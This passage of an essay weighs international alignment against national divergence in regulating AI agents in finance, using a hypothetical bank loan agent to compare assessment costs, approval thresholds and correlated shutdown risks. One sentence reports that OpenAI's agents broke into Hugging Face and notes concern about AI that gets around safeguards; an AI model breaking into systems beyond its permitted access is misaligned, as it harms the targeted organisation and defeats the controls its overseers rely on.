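Mohanty argues that international coordination on agents is unavoidable. Agents that shop for people send data and payments across borders, and attackers who use agents are rarely in the same country as their victims. The argument is strongest for personal agents. A London household's agent might use an American model to buy a £150 fan from a German shop, and three countries' rules could apply to the order. The argument is weaker for the loan agent, because each subsidiary serves its own customers under its own licence.

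One technology executive interviewed by Mohanty said companies had not coordinated on their own because they feared antitrust investigations. Another predicted that only a high-profile security incident would bring them together. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The first political responses were mostly national bills and inquiries. In its October report on the FSB's stronger advice, The Express Tribune linked a series of such incidents to policymakers' growing concern about AI that gets around safeguards.

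Businesses and their lawyers mainly argue that differences between the rules raise costs. Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025) warned that the EU, the US, the UK and Asia were taking sharply different approaches, which made cross-border work more complex. Law firms earn money from that complexity, but GFMA, whose members pay for it, also supports a globally consistent approach.

Suppose a full assessment of the loan agent takes 300 hours, of which 210 cover matters that are the same everywhere, such as its permissions and error rate. Four separate assessments would take 1,200 hours. If all four supervisors accepted a single assessment of the common part, the bank would spend 210 hours on that and 90 on each city's own rules, for a total of 570. This would save more than half the work without any country changing its law.

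The most persuasive argument for aligning the rules is that some risks spread across firms and borders. In the Dubai Financial Services Authority's paper, Bryan Zhang writes that defensive actions that protect one institution can amplify disruption when many institutions take them at once. Suppose the supplier of the loan agent's model reports a security flaw, and 50 banks in four countries switch their agents off that afternoon. Each bank has acted sensibly, but thousands of customers may be unable to change a payment due the next day. Zhang argues that nobody can fully assess such risks from within one firm or one jurisdiction. Lower compliance costs mostly benefit large companies, but an agreed way to share warnings would also protect ordinary customers.

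### The case for keeping differences

The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* argues against a single model for every country and explains regulatory differences as adaptations to local conditions. It acknowledges that these differences raise companies' costs, and that governments also use their regulatory models to compete for influence. Legal tradition explains many of the loan agent's local duties. A customer in Frankfurt has a right under data protection law, one in London can complain to an ombudsman, and one in New York may depend more on a lawsuit or an examiner. Copying one part of a country's system elsewhere may achieve little without the institutions that support it.

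Advocates of experimentation want regulators to avoid fixing rules too soon. The UK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* supports rules that focus on outcomes and do not single out a technology. Some members of TheCityUK also want non-binding examples of how the rules apply, while others want clarification only where a problem is clearly defined and shown to exist. If London used the £500 trigger for a year and Singapore the £100 one, supervisors could compare how many customers were harmed under each, and would learn much more than if everyone started with the same trigger. The experiment would be useful only if banks reported the results, and more customers would be harmed in the city with the worse trigger.

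Early agreement could also spread a weak control. Gardhouse and colleagues offer their criticism of the EU AI Act as a lesson for other jurisdictions, though they do not oppose alignment. A country that copied the Act's pre-sale checks could also end up handling risks that arise in use poorly, and companies that had paid to comply would then resist change.

The FSB nearly made such a mistake when it drafted advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The episode supports both sides. An international consultation revealed the problem within four months, but the FSB could easily remove the phrase because no country had yet written it into law.

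*Governance by Design* (2026) proposes a compromise in which every jurisdiction requires the same functions, such as ways to set and enforce limits on agents, but decides their content for itself. The paper predicts that the EU's and Singapore's approaches will conflict when they apply to the same agents. But Singapore's framework is voluntary, so the bank can usually follow both, and open conflict should be rare. Another difficulty with the compromise is that regulators have already agreed on the function of approval and left its content open, and the engineer still does not know whether to enter £100 or £500.

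Countries have little reason to differ on how an agent proves its identity, what format its logs take, or how companies report an incident to authorities abroad, so these are better candidates for alignment. Thresholds and remedies depend more on national choices about who should bear a loss. Mohanty acknowledges that some major powers flatly oppose multilateral governance of AI, which makes a treaty on agents unlikely soon. Standards bodies and bank supervisors can agree on a log format without a treaty, and suppliers would have a commercial reason to adopt it in every market.
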